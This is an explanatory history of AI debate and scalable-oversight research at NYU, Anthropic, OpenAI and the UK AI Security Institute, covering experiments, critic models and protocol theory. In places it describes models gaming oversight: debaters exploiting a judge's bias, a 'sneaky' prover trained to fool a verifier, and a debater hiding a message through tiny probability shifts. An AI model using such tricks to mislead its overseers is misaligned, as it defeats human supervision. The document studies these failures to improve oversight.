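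Some participants cross-examined the assistant by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately, to see whether it would contradict itself. Others asked it for a quotation from the story and checked the quotation. Participants still trusted the assistant too much. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, so about one answer should have been wrong, but about 16 were. The assistant had made confident, plausible mistakes that the participants didn't know enough to catch, and there was no opponent to point them out.

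### Debates between students

Bowman's NYU group then tested debate with people in every role, much as Irving and Askell had proposed in 2019. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein did most of the work, which Bowman described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. They hired members of the university's debate team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. The questions came from QuALITY, with the answer options cut to two. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the short excerpts they quoted.

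In the later part of the study, judges picked the right answer about 84% of the time with debate, about ten percentage points more than with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies, because a judge with only a consultant has to look for every objection alone.

Bowman found this both reassuring and worrying. Judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, even after months of practice and careful discussion. Although the NYU debaters could settle many disputes by quoting a sentence, their judges fell short of the 90% that OpenAI's team had aimed for on physics puzzles.

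### A plan with a different kind of debate

By 2023 Bowman and his Anthropic colleague Tamera Lanham had drafted a joint research plan for Anthropic and NYU. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes several changes to the 2018 proposal. The judge is trained as well as the debaters, using questions with known answers. The debate has no set structure, because the debaters should learn what convinces the judge and the judge should learn which arguments to trust. The judge can also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. The plan presents this as a partial answer to obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest debater gains nothing by confusing a judge who doesn't have to choose.

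The largest change from the 2018 proposal is that the judge evaluates the whole argument. In the original, the judge settles only the final disagreement, so debate could in theory answer questions whose full argument nobody could read. Anthropic and NYU gave up that goal and aimed only for answers that a debater could fully justify to the judge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman accepted that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a person. He said the original proposal was meant to cover such cases, but he thought it still had theoretical problems to solve first.

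This makes the judge less dependent on the debaters. When an audience member asked what happens if both debaters overlook the same mistake, Bowman answered that the judge has to check every piece of evidence and every step. A successful case would often be close to a proof, and would therefore take a lot of work. The opponent makes the checking easier and safer but can't replace it. Requiring these checks is a sensible response to the failure of OpenAI's human debates, but it also makes debate much less attractive for training, which needs an enormous number of verdicts.

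### Training Claude 2 to debate

Ansh Radhakrishnan led the first training experiments, which used versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Earlier models had failed at longer exchanges, so each debater wrote a single essay without seeing its opponent's and had to guess what the opponent would argue. Judges had to decide every debate, a rule the team said it adopted for simplicity.

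The task again used QuALITY questions with two answer options. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

Claude 2 played both debaters. For each option, the judge produces a raw score called a logit, and the difference between the two logits sets the rewards:

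*r*<sub>A</sub> = logit(A) − logit(B)  and  *r*<sub>B</sub> = logit(B) − logit(A)

The difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gives A. If the judge thinks A is 75% likely and B 25%, debater A gets ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 and debater B gets −1.1. The rewards always add up to zero, as in the 2018 game. The team had also added a score from a preference model but found it unnecessary.

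The debaters became more persuasive. Bowman reported a gain of about 100 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, which means that a trained debater should beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. The judge improved too. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* compares it with a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments:

| Training steps | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge |
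|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge didn't improve on new questions, so the other judge must have learned something about evaluating arguments. With only 500 test questions, each figure could be off by three or four points, but comparisons between the judges are more reliable because they all answered the same questions.

It is less clear that training the debaters helped judges find the truth. The figures for each judge are averages over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge. When the team looked at debater strength separately, stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy. Judges also did much worse when the dishonest debater was stronger. In theory, better play should favour the truth, but Claude 2's debates didn't show this.

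The debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with a judge that wasn't being trained, a debater defending the wrong answer would open by admitting that the right one "might appear to be correct" at first glance, then claim that a closer look supported its own. The judge tended to favour this formula whatever the evidence. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem, but only because the researchers had the correct answers to train it on. Without known answers, a company would have to train the judge on other questions, so debate would still depend on the judge's skill generalizing.

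### Why hidden stories make debate look good

Two later studies used similar reading tasks and got better results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had language models debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who heard no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then provided the best evidence from the reading studies that the opponent matters. They found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate, while training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not.

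But a hidden story gives debate several advantages:

- The judge starts with almost no information, so almost any honest excerpt will help. A comparison with a judge who has read nothing sets a very low standard.
- A program can confirm that a quotation is real. It can't do the same for a step in a scientific argument.
- The judge would understand the story if they had it. They lack a text, whereas the supervisor of a very capable model may have all the evidence and still not be able to follow it.
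- Each question has an answer that a careful reader can find, so the honest debater usually has a short argument available. This leaves little room for obfuscated arguments.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman pointed out another limit. If a debate over a story goes on long enough, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can ignore them and read the story. DeepMind researchers confirmed in a 2024 study that the task matters a great deal, since most of debate's advantage over an unaided judge disappeared when the judge could see everything.

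The researchers knew about the problem. Rein and others at NYU built a harder test, GPQA, from biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Specialists in the same field can answer them, but scientists from other fields usually fail even after searching online for half an hour or more. GPT-4 with a search tool scored 39%. Bowman wanted to run debates on these questions but said the models of 2023 weren't good enough, so the more important experiment was again postponed for lack of capable debaters.

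### What became of the work

Researchers evidently kept exchanging ideas about debate across organizations after the dispersal from OpenAI. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* thanks Askell, Irving and Daniel Ziegler for help or feedback, along with Jan Leike, who later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. It also thanks Khan, Hughes and Arnesen, whose own debate papers came out the following year.

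The update concluded that debate showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting". The most important next step it proposed was to train a judge on many tasks with known answers, freeze it, and see whether debaters could lead it to the truth on an unfamiliar task. That test would be much closer to what production training would require than another reading experiment. A reply under the post mentioned plans for a full paper but gave no date. The NYU group continued in 2024, with a "postmortem" on debates about computer code in May and an update on training debaters in July, before Arnesen's paper.

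In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debate as a "last resort", or as a way to verify that a model is safe and that other methods for making it truthful work. A small group of highly trained judges might be enough for that. This would be a valuable use of debate, but he didn't seem to have Claude's main training in mind.

Anthropic still listed "versions of AI-AI debate" among its research in March 2023. This shows that the company was interested in the method at the time, but doesn't establish how it trained Claude then or trains it now. In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all rely on some mixture of scalable oversight, monitoring and training a model's character. He said Anthropic's character training puts more weight on virtues and explanations, while OpenAI's puts more on a larger number of rules. He also believed that companies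 train models on tasks without clear answers by asking a model to judge the results, though he stressed that he hadn't worked at one of them during this period and couldn't be certain. Such training has an AI judge but no opponent, so it is closer to Constitutional AI than to debate.

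## OpenAI after the departures: model-written critiques in place of debate

OpenAI still had an alignment team after Christiano and Amodei left. It included Jeff Wu, as well as Long Ouyang and William Saunders, who had both worked on the human debate experiments. Their new leader, Jan Leike, brought a different method. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling before he joined OpenAI in early 2021.

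Recursive reward modelling means training one model to help people judge another. For example, one model proposes a plan and a second names its biggest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and then rates the plan. If that decision is too hard, a third model can help, and so on.

Giving a human evaluator a model-written critique is very close to holding a short debate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that in a two-step debate the person judges only the critique, and the answer fails if the critique holds up. In recursive reward modelling, the person judges the answer with the help of the critique, so they can still reject a bad answer when the critique misses what is wrong with it.

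### One mention of debate

Leike, Wu and John Schulman presented the team's plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). RLHF was the company's main technique for aligning the models it sold, but they didn't expect it to be enough for tasks that people can't evaluate. They wanted to use techniques like recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification, but the plan mentions debate only once. Its "main direction" was recursive reward modelling, and its examples were models that summarize books, support their answers with quotations from the web, and criticize their own output.

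The team's goal was also more limited than that of the 2018 debate paper. It wanted to build a system just capable enough to do alignment research, which would then help find ways to align its successors. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike accepted that recursive reward modelling won't scale indefinitely, but he thought it only had to scale far enough for people to supervise a lot of automated alignment research.

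Leike's argument depends on evaluation being easier than generation, a principle he thought also underlies debate "to some extent". One of his examples is the NeurIPS conference, where a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since committees reject most papers. As a counterexample, he noted that someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this trick won't find it. Checking work is much harder when its author wants to deceive the checker, and debate was designed for that case.

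### Summarizing books in pieces

The team's first large project after Leike's arrival was closer to amplification than to debate. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the project, which OpenAI published about eight months after Christiano left. Daniel Ziegler worked on it full-time for most of its duration.

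The method works like this:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. It joins those summaries together and summarizes them in turn, until one summary of the whole book is left.
4. People write example summaries for individual steps, or compare two of the model's attempts. The model learns from the examples and then, through RLHF, from the comparisons.

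A person who rates a later step reads only the summaries that went into it, so nobody has to read the book. Without this shortcut, each piece of training data for a full book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

To test the model, Wu and colleagues paid two people per book to read the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. These readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and more than 15% a 5. On average the summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

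Some of the mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Someone who reads only the passage can't catch this mistake, and neither can someone who rates the summary at the next level up. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where the importance of a detail may become clear only much later.

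The project kept debate's idea that people can supervise a big task by splitting it into pieces small enough to check, but it dropped the opposing debater. An opponent that had read the chapter could have quoted the lines about dancing. In this project, a fixed program chose the pieces, and no model was rewarded for finding mistakes.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

In the next project, Saunders and colleagues reintroduced the critic. They trained models to answer questions about a text, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a model's summary gives the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is actually a video game, because the king is Steve from Minecraft.

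The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others could see eight critiques written by the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, sometimes deliberately planting a flaw that was hard to spot.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
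| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their authors considered valid | 73% | 71% |

People found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. The planted flaws are the best evidence, because they show that people weren't just agreeing with whatever the model suggested. Even with help, though, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy for people, who needed about ten minutes at most, so a critic had little room to help.

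This critic resembles one side of a debate, but without the competition. It learned by imitating critiques that people had written and received no reward for defeating an answer. The model that wrote the summary couldn't reply. The researchers also didn't use the improved judgments to train a better summarizer, although they named this as a possible next step.

### Recognizing a flaw without being able to state it

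Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models described all the flaws they could detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first was to keep the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. The second was to have the model criticize both answers, have a person judge how serious each critique was, and keep the answer with the milder one. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information that its critiques don't get across.

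On summaries, the model's rating picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On the synthetic tasks, which a program could check, the rating did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques have an advantage in this test because someone checks whether each one is valid, while nobody checks the rating.

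The gap matters for debate because the judge hears only what the debaters say. If a critic can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why, the bad answer wins and training rewards it. Over time the answering model would learn to make mistakes that critics can't explain. DeepMind's critic later had much the same difficulty, which is separate from the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor, and could then rate a summary correctly without detecting any flaw.

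Leike called the gap "surprisingly small" and wrote that the team had since struggled to find a clear example of it in toy tasks or in a set of coding problems made for the purpose. He took this as evidence that eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano had left to work on, might not be severe in the models of the time, although it worried him that larger models didn't narrow the gap.

An appendix to the same paper describes a small test of debate. The researchers took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and tried to pick out the honest one. To imitate a two-step debate, they had the model write several critiques of each summary and used a score to predict how helpful a person would find the best one. The summary whose best critique scored higher was judged misleading. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below what the model achieved by rating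 the summaries directly. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive two-step debate probably wouldn't work as well as RLHF on this task.

This result is only weak evidence against debate. No model was trained by debating, the score may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws, and people could judge the summaries reasonably well without help. Still, debate did lose a direct, if crude, comparison at OpenAI in 2022. The same paper had shown that critiques help people, so it isn't surprising that the team continued with critiques.

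### CriticGPT and ChatGPT's training data

Two years later, OpenAI tried a stronger critic on its own product's data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The training had three main steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and writes down what the bug is. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
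2. Several models criticize the code, and the contractor ranks their critiques. Knowing where the bug is makes this much easier.
3. CriticGPT trains on the rankings with RLHF.

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with human contractors from the pool it used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

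CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this rate by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus to the reward model's score for each problem listed. With a higher bonus, CriticGPT caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did.

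The experiment closest to production used answers from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large set of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

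The comparison may slightly overstate how much the critic helped reviewers. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged as suspicious, which probably had more mistakes than average, so some of the difference may come from the choice of answers to review. That selection would also be useful to a company, which could use the critic to decide which answers its reviewers should check. The result shows that the human ratings behind ChatGPT contained mistakes that a critic could help find.

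But McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new ChatGPT on the better ratings, which they considered the ideal test, because they found it too expensive. Instead, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They explained that this assumption could fail if the critic has a consistent bias, because it could put the same mistake into thousands of ratings, and RLHF would teach that mistake to the model.

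CriticGPT kept the critic from debate and tested it with real contractors and real data, which no debate experiment had done. As in the 2022 study, the code's author couldn't reply, and the critic was rewarded for how people judged its critiques rather than for winning. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that one round of criticism may be much weaker than debate. They also hadn't tested complicated bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to and which a debate with replies might help with.

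CriticGPT fit easily into OpenAI's existing process. Contractors still produced ratings in the same format, so RLHF could use them as before.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

OpenAI did work on one training game with a dishonest player. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted people to be able to check a model's solutions to mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it solved each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check a solution did noticeably worse than they had with solutions written before this training.

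In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. In its "helpful" role, the prover should give a correct solution, and in its "sneaky" role, a wrong one that looks correct. In each round, the verifier first learns from earlier provers' solutions, using the known answers, and then the prover trains against this verifier.

Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts in the same role at the same problem. The prover's reward is

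- *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or less

The reward thus always penalizes an unconvincing solution, even one that suits the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but it worked less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

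Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover solved more problems, and the hurried contractors judged its solutions more accurately. By the end, people could check its work about as well as the untrained model's, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". A company that wanted the best scores would have a reason not to train its models this way, although Kirchner's team thought a model might avoid most of the loss by solving the problem first and writing a readable proof afterwards.

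The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and failed to produce readable solutions when the two were equal. The lower limit on the verifier's relative computing power resembles the threshold Irving had suspected for debate.

This game has more in common with debate than CriticGPT does, because a weak judge faces a player trained to mislead it. But the two provers never argue, since the verifier reads one solution at a time and nobody points out the sneaky prover's mistake. Kirchner and colleagues therefore compare the set-up to consultancy and, in complexity theory, to NP, which corresponds to a single agent without an opponent. The game also needs an answer key, which debate was meant to do without. The problems were at grade-school level.

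### The end of the Superalignment team

Both 2024 papers came from Superalignment, a larger effort OpenAI announced in July 2023. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. According to *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured and gave it four years to work out how to align a superintelligence. The plan was again to build an automated alignment researcher. The commentary welcomed the resources but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

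The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained that the company hadn't given his team the computing power it had promised (Booth, 2024, *Jan Leike*, a TIME profile). He continued working on scalable oversight at Anthropic. Saunders had also left OpenAI by then. The paper on prover-verifier games, which came out that summer, listed three of its six authors, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, as having done the work while at OpenAI.

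This second loss of staff probably did more damage to OpenAI's work on critics than the departures of 2020 and 2021 had done to debate. Leike, who had led the work on critics for three years, left just after his team had tested a critic on ChatGPT's data and before anyone had published the obvious next experiment. His departure can't explain why OpenAI preferred critiques to debate, because his team had made that choice by 2022, when it had both researchers who knew debate and large models to try it on.

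None of the four papers describes a released OpenAI model trained through debate or on ratings made with the help of a critic model. It is unconfirmed whether the company has used either method in production training since 2024.

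## The UK AI Security Institute and Resolution: debate as theory and safety case

Of the 2018 paper's three authors, only Irving kept developing debate himself for years after leaving OpenAI. In April 2024 he moved from DeepMind to the UK AI Safety Institute, where he became chief scientist. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises officials on their risks. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

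In his essay about the move, Irving gave several reasons for it, none specific to debate. He wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought many methods could work in principle, but all still had to reach important milestones before anyone could rely on them. He wanted governments to understand this and to help AI companies coordinate. He also thought that very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, and all but one of the people he asked for advice told him to join the institute. He added that it was a relief to leave company work, which improves safety but also speeds up AI.

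### What a government institute can do for a training method

The institute doesn't build frontier models for the public, so it can't put debate into production training. Instead, it can develop the theory, fund research elsewhere, and set out what evidence would justify trusting a method. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a government body has close contact with national security agencies, policymakers and other governments. Foreign governments listened more to research by groups such as METR when the institute presented it alongside its own. But the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones.

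Governments might also change which alignment methods are practical for companies. Irving suspects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, which makes them hard to adopt while companies are racing. He suggested that during a temporary pause, which the institute can recommend but not impose, companies might be able to use a method two to ten times slower. Debate could be such a method, since DeepMind's training study found it slower than RLAIF.

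Irving spent most of his early time at the UK AI Security Institute on safety cases for loss of control. The institute later formed an alignment team, whose first focus, it said, was using scalable oversight to train honest systems. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described the team's two tasks as building safety cases and funding alignment research. In his view, existing methods can't supervise the hardest tasks even if models don't deceive their trainers.

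### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters that can compute anything, which no real model can. While Irving was still at DeepMind, he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras replaced this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They required that the honest debater not need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgments stay fixed however long the computation is. If a model drafts a legal contract, for example, a person should have to read the same number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

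Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. It starts from a procedure for answering the question, in which each step is either a simple calculation or a question for a person. Then:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number that neither of them controls, and it settles the result of the step according to Alice's probability.
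3. Bob estimates the same probability by running the step many times himself. If Alice's figure is too far off, he stops the debate.
4. The judge then checks only that step, by collecting human judgments, and rules for whoever was right about it.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer.

An obfuscated argument can't survive this, because every step is small enough for Bob to check. But "fixed" doesn't mean small. The number of judgments the judge collects is

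*r* = 192 × *d*² × ln 100, where *d* = 150*K*

and *K* measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small errors in the judgments. Even with *K* = 1, *r* is about 20 million. Proofs like this use generous constants, so a real system might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The greater drawback is that Alice has to write out every step, so the debate no longer follows one short path through the argument. Under the new rules, a model that submits a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works.

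*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols for the same kind of computation with a single prover and no opponent. If such protocols become practical, some of debate's guarantees may not need a second debater.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to get the short path back. In the older recursive debates, Bob has to point to the false part of Alice's argument, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. In the new protocol, Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and it is Alice who has to show that he is wrong:

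1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that depends on how far he agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The system draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains if this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
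5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Take the argument of 100 steps in which exactly one step is false and neither side can find it. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true, that exactly one of them is false, and that the conclusion is therefore false. These statements are consistent. Alice now has to find a step for which 99% is wrong. If she picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average she gets

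0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice's trick no longer works. Bob doesn't need to know the true probabilities, only to give ones that Alice can't distinguish from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find these by repeatedly testing his estimates against Alice and correcting them wherever she can detect an error.

### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob again says that each is 99% likely and exactly one is false. Alice knows they are all true, but she can pick only one step and gains only 0.01. Rewards in the next round have to be 100 times as large to make up for a full point that Bob's false doubt lost her at the top.

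In a more robust argument, the conclusion fails only if at least 20 of the 100 steps are false. Bob then can't reject the conclusion without giving some step at most an 80% chance of being true. Alice picks that step and gains at least 0.2, so rewards have to grow only fivefold.

The protocol calls this factor ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

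P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

So ρ is 100 for the argument that needs every step and 5 for the sturdier one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. They expect ρ to be small wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in law or empirical science. They also think people should distrust arguments that depend on very exact probabilities anyway.

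The first version of the paper defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the main theorem didn't hold with that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under the corrected theorem, if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can earn a positive reward on average against any Bob, however powerful. If she is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power than hers can limit her reward to about what her share of right answers justifies. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so when an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects true answers instead of accepting false ones.

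This failure is safe, but it limits what the result achieves. A judge in OpenAI's experiments could also have been safe by rejecting every long argument. Prover-estimator debate improves on this only if honest debaters can usually find a stable argument, and no theorem can settle whether they can. Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic about that in 2020.

The margins in the proof are also very thin. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, that is 1/4,096. A second theorem covers the equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. She answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε if each assumption about the argument fails on at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions. To guarantee 95% correct answers in this example, each assumption could fail on only about two questions in a million. Training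 would also have to come equally close to the equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't establish that it would.

The number of subclaims must also stay small. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round, so each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by eight. With ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion. The protocol improves on writing out the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than *q*. These are worst-case bounds, and a neural network might estimate the probabilities with far less computation, but only an experiment could show that.

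### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge must read. Two of its six authors were at the institute, two at DeepMind and two at universities, so Irving was still working with old colleagues after he left DeepMind.

Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the number of bits (single ones or zeros) that the judge reads is at most

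log₂(*s*) + 3

This comes to about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Nearly all of these bits only give the step's location, so the judge examines only one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then extend the method to every problem that debate can solve efficiently, roughly the class PSPACE. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation about that debate, and Bob looks for an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads still grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that a judge who chooses at random what to read can't do meaningfully better.

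They write that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries regardless of its complexity. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit, and harder problems can need some multiple of that. Even so, a judge could read a few hundred bits in a minute.

The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments, which arise because debaters have limits. It also assumes that each step has a definite right answer, while people who judge values may disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both assumptions among their open problems, along with judges that are language models and whether debates between real models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

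### A right verdict with a hidden message

All of this theory is about getting the judge to the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue, of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, object that a debater can lead a judge to the right verdict and still influence them in other ways. For example, a debater that has to prove a bridge is unsafe can choose among several true arguments, and it might pick the ones that also suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge would be right that the bridge is unsafe, but would also come to believe that maintenance was neglected, which nobody examined.

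Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate. At each step, Alice moves her stated probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden fact she wants to convey. Bob's estimates are imprecise, so he has to tolerate small differences. If Alice's shift Δ stays below 1/(16*d*), she wins about as often as she would by being honest. But a reader can combine the shifts across the whole transcript. Over *T* steps, the information they reveal about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the reader can recover much of it.

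The channel is narrow because, with *K* = 1, the largest shift is 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal shifts about a tenth the size of those detectable in a single step. In their theorem, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps up a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more work from the judge and covers only this way of sending a message.

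The earlier theorems still hold, but because of this objection a company couldn't cite them as proof that reading a debate is harmless, especially if the debaters can choose which true evidence to present.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, sets out what a company would have to show, beyond theorems about ideal debaters, to argue that its own model is safe. The sketch starts with a claim about the system's safety, breaks it down into smaller claims, and explains at each step why the smaller claims are enough. A finished case would also have to answer anything that might defeat the argument.

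UK AISI summarises the argument in two steps. First, debate should produce outer alignment, meaning that the training reward favours the behaviour people want. This requires guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviours, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Second, outer alignment, combined with training that continues while the system is in use, should produce enough inner alignment, meaning that the model adopts the aims the reward favours. UK AISI claims this only for low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is a disaster.

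A company that wanted to rely on this argument would need evidence for each part:

| Part of the argument | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Debate rewards honesty | Honest debaters win on the company's own tasks, including tasks without answer keys |
| Training explores enough | The model hasn't settled on a dishonest strategy because it never tried a better one, or avoided trying it |
| Obfuscated arguments can't win | Debaters can usually find stable arguments for true answers |
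| Human input is good | People reliably settle the questions that debates end in |
| Continued training keeps the model honest | New dishonesty shows up in debates, and training corrects it before serious harm |
| The use is low-stakes | No undetected lie can cause a catastrophe on its own |

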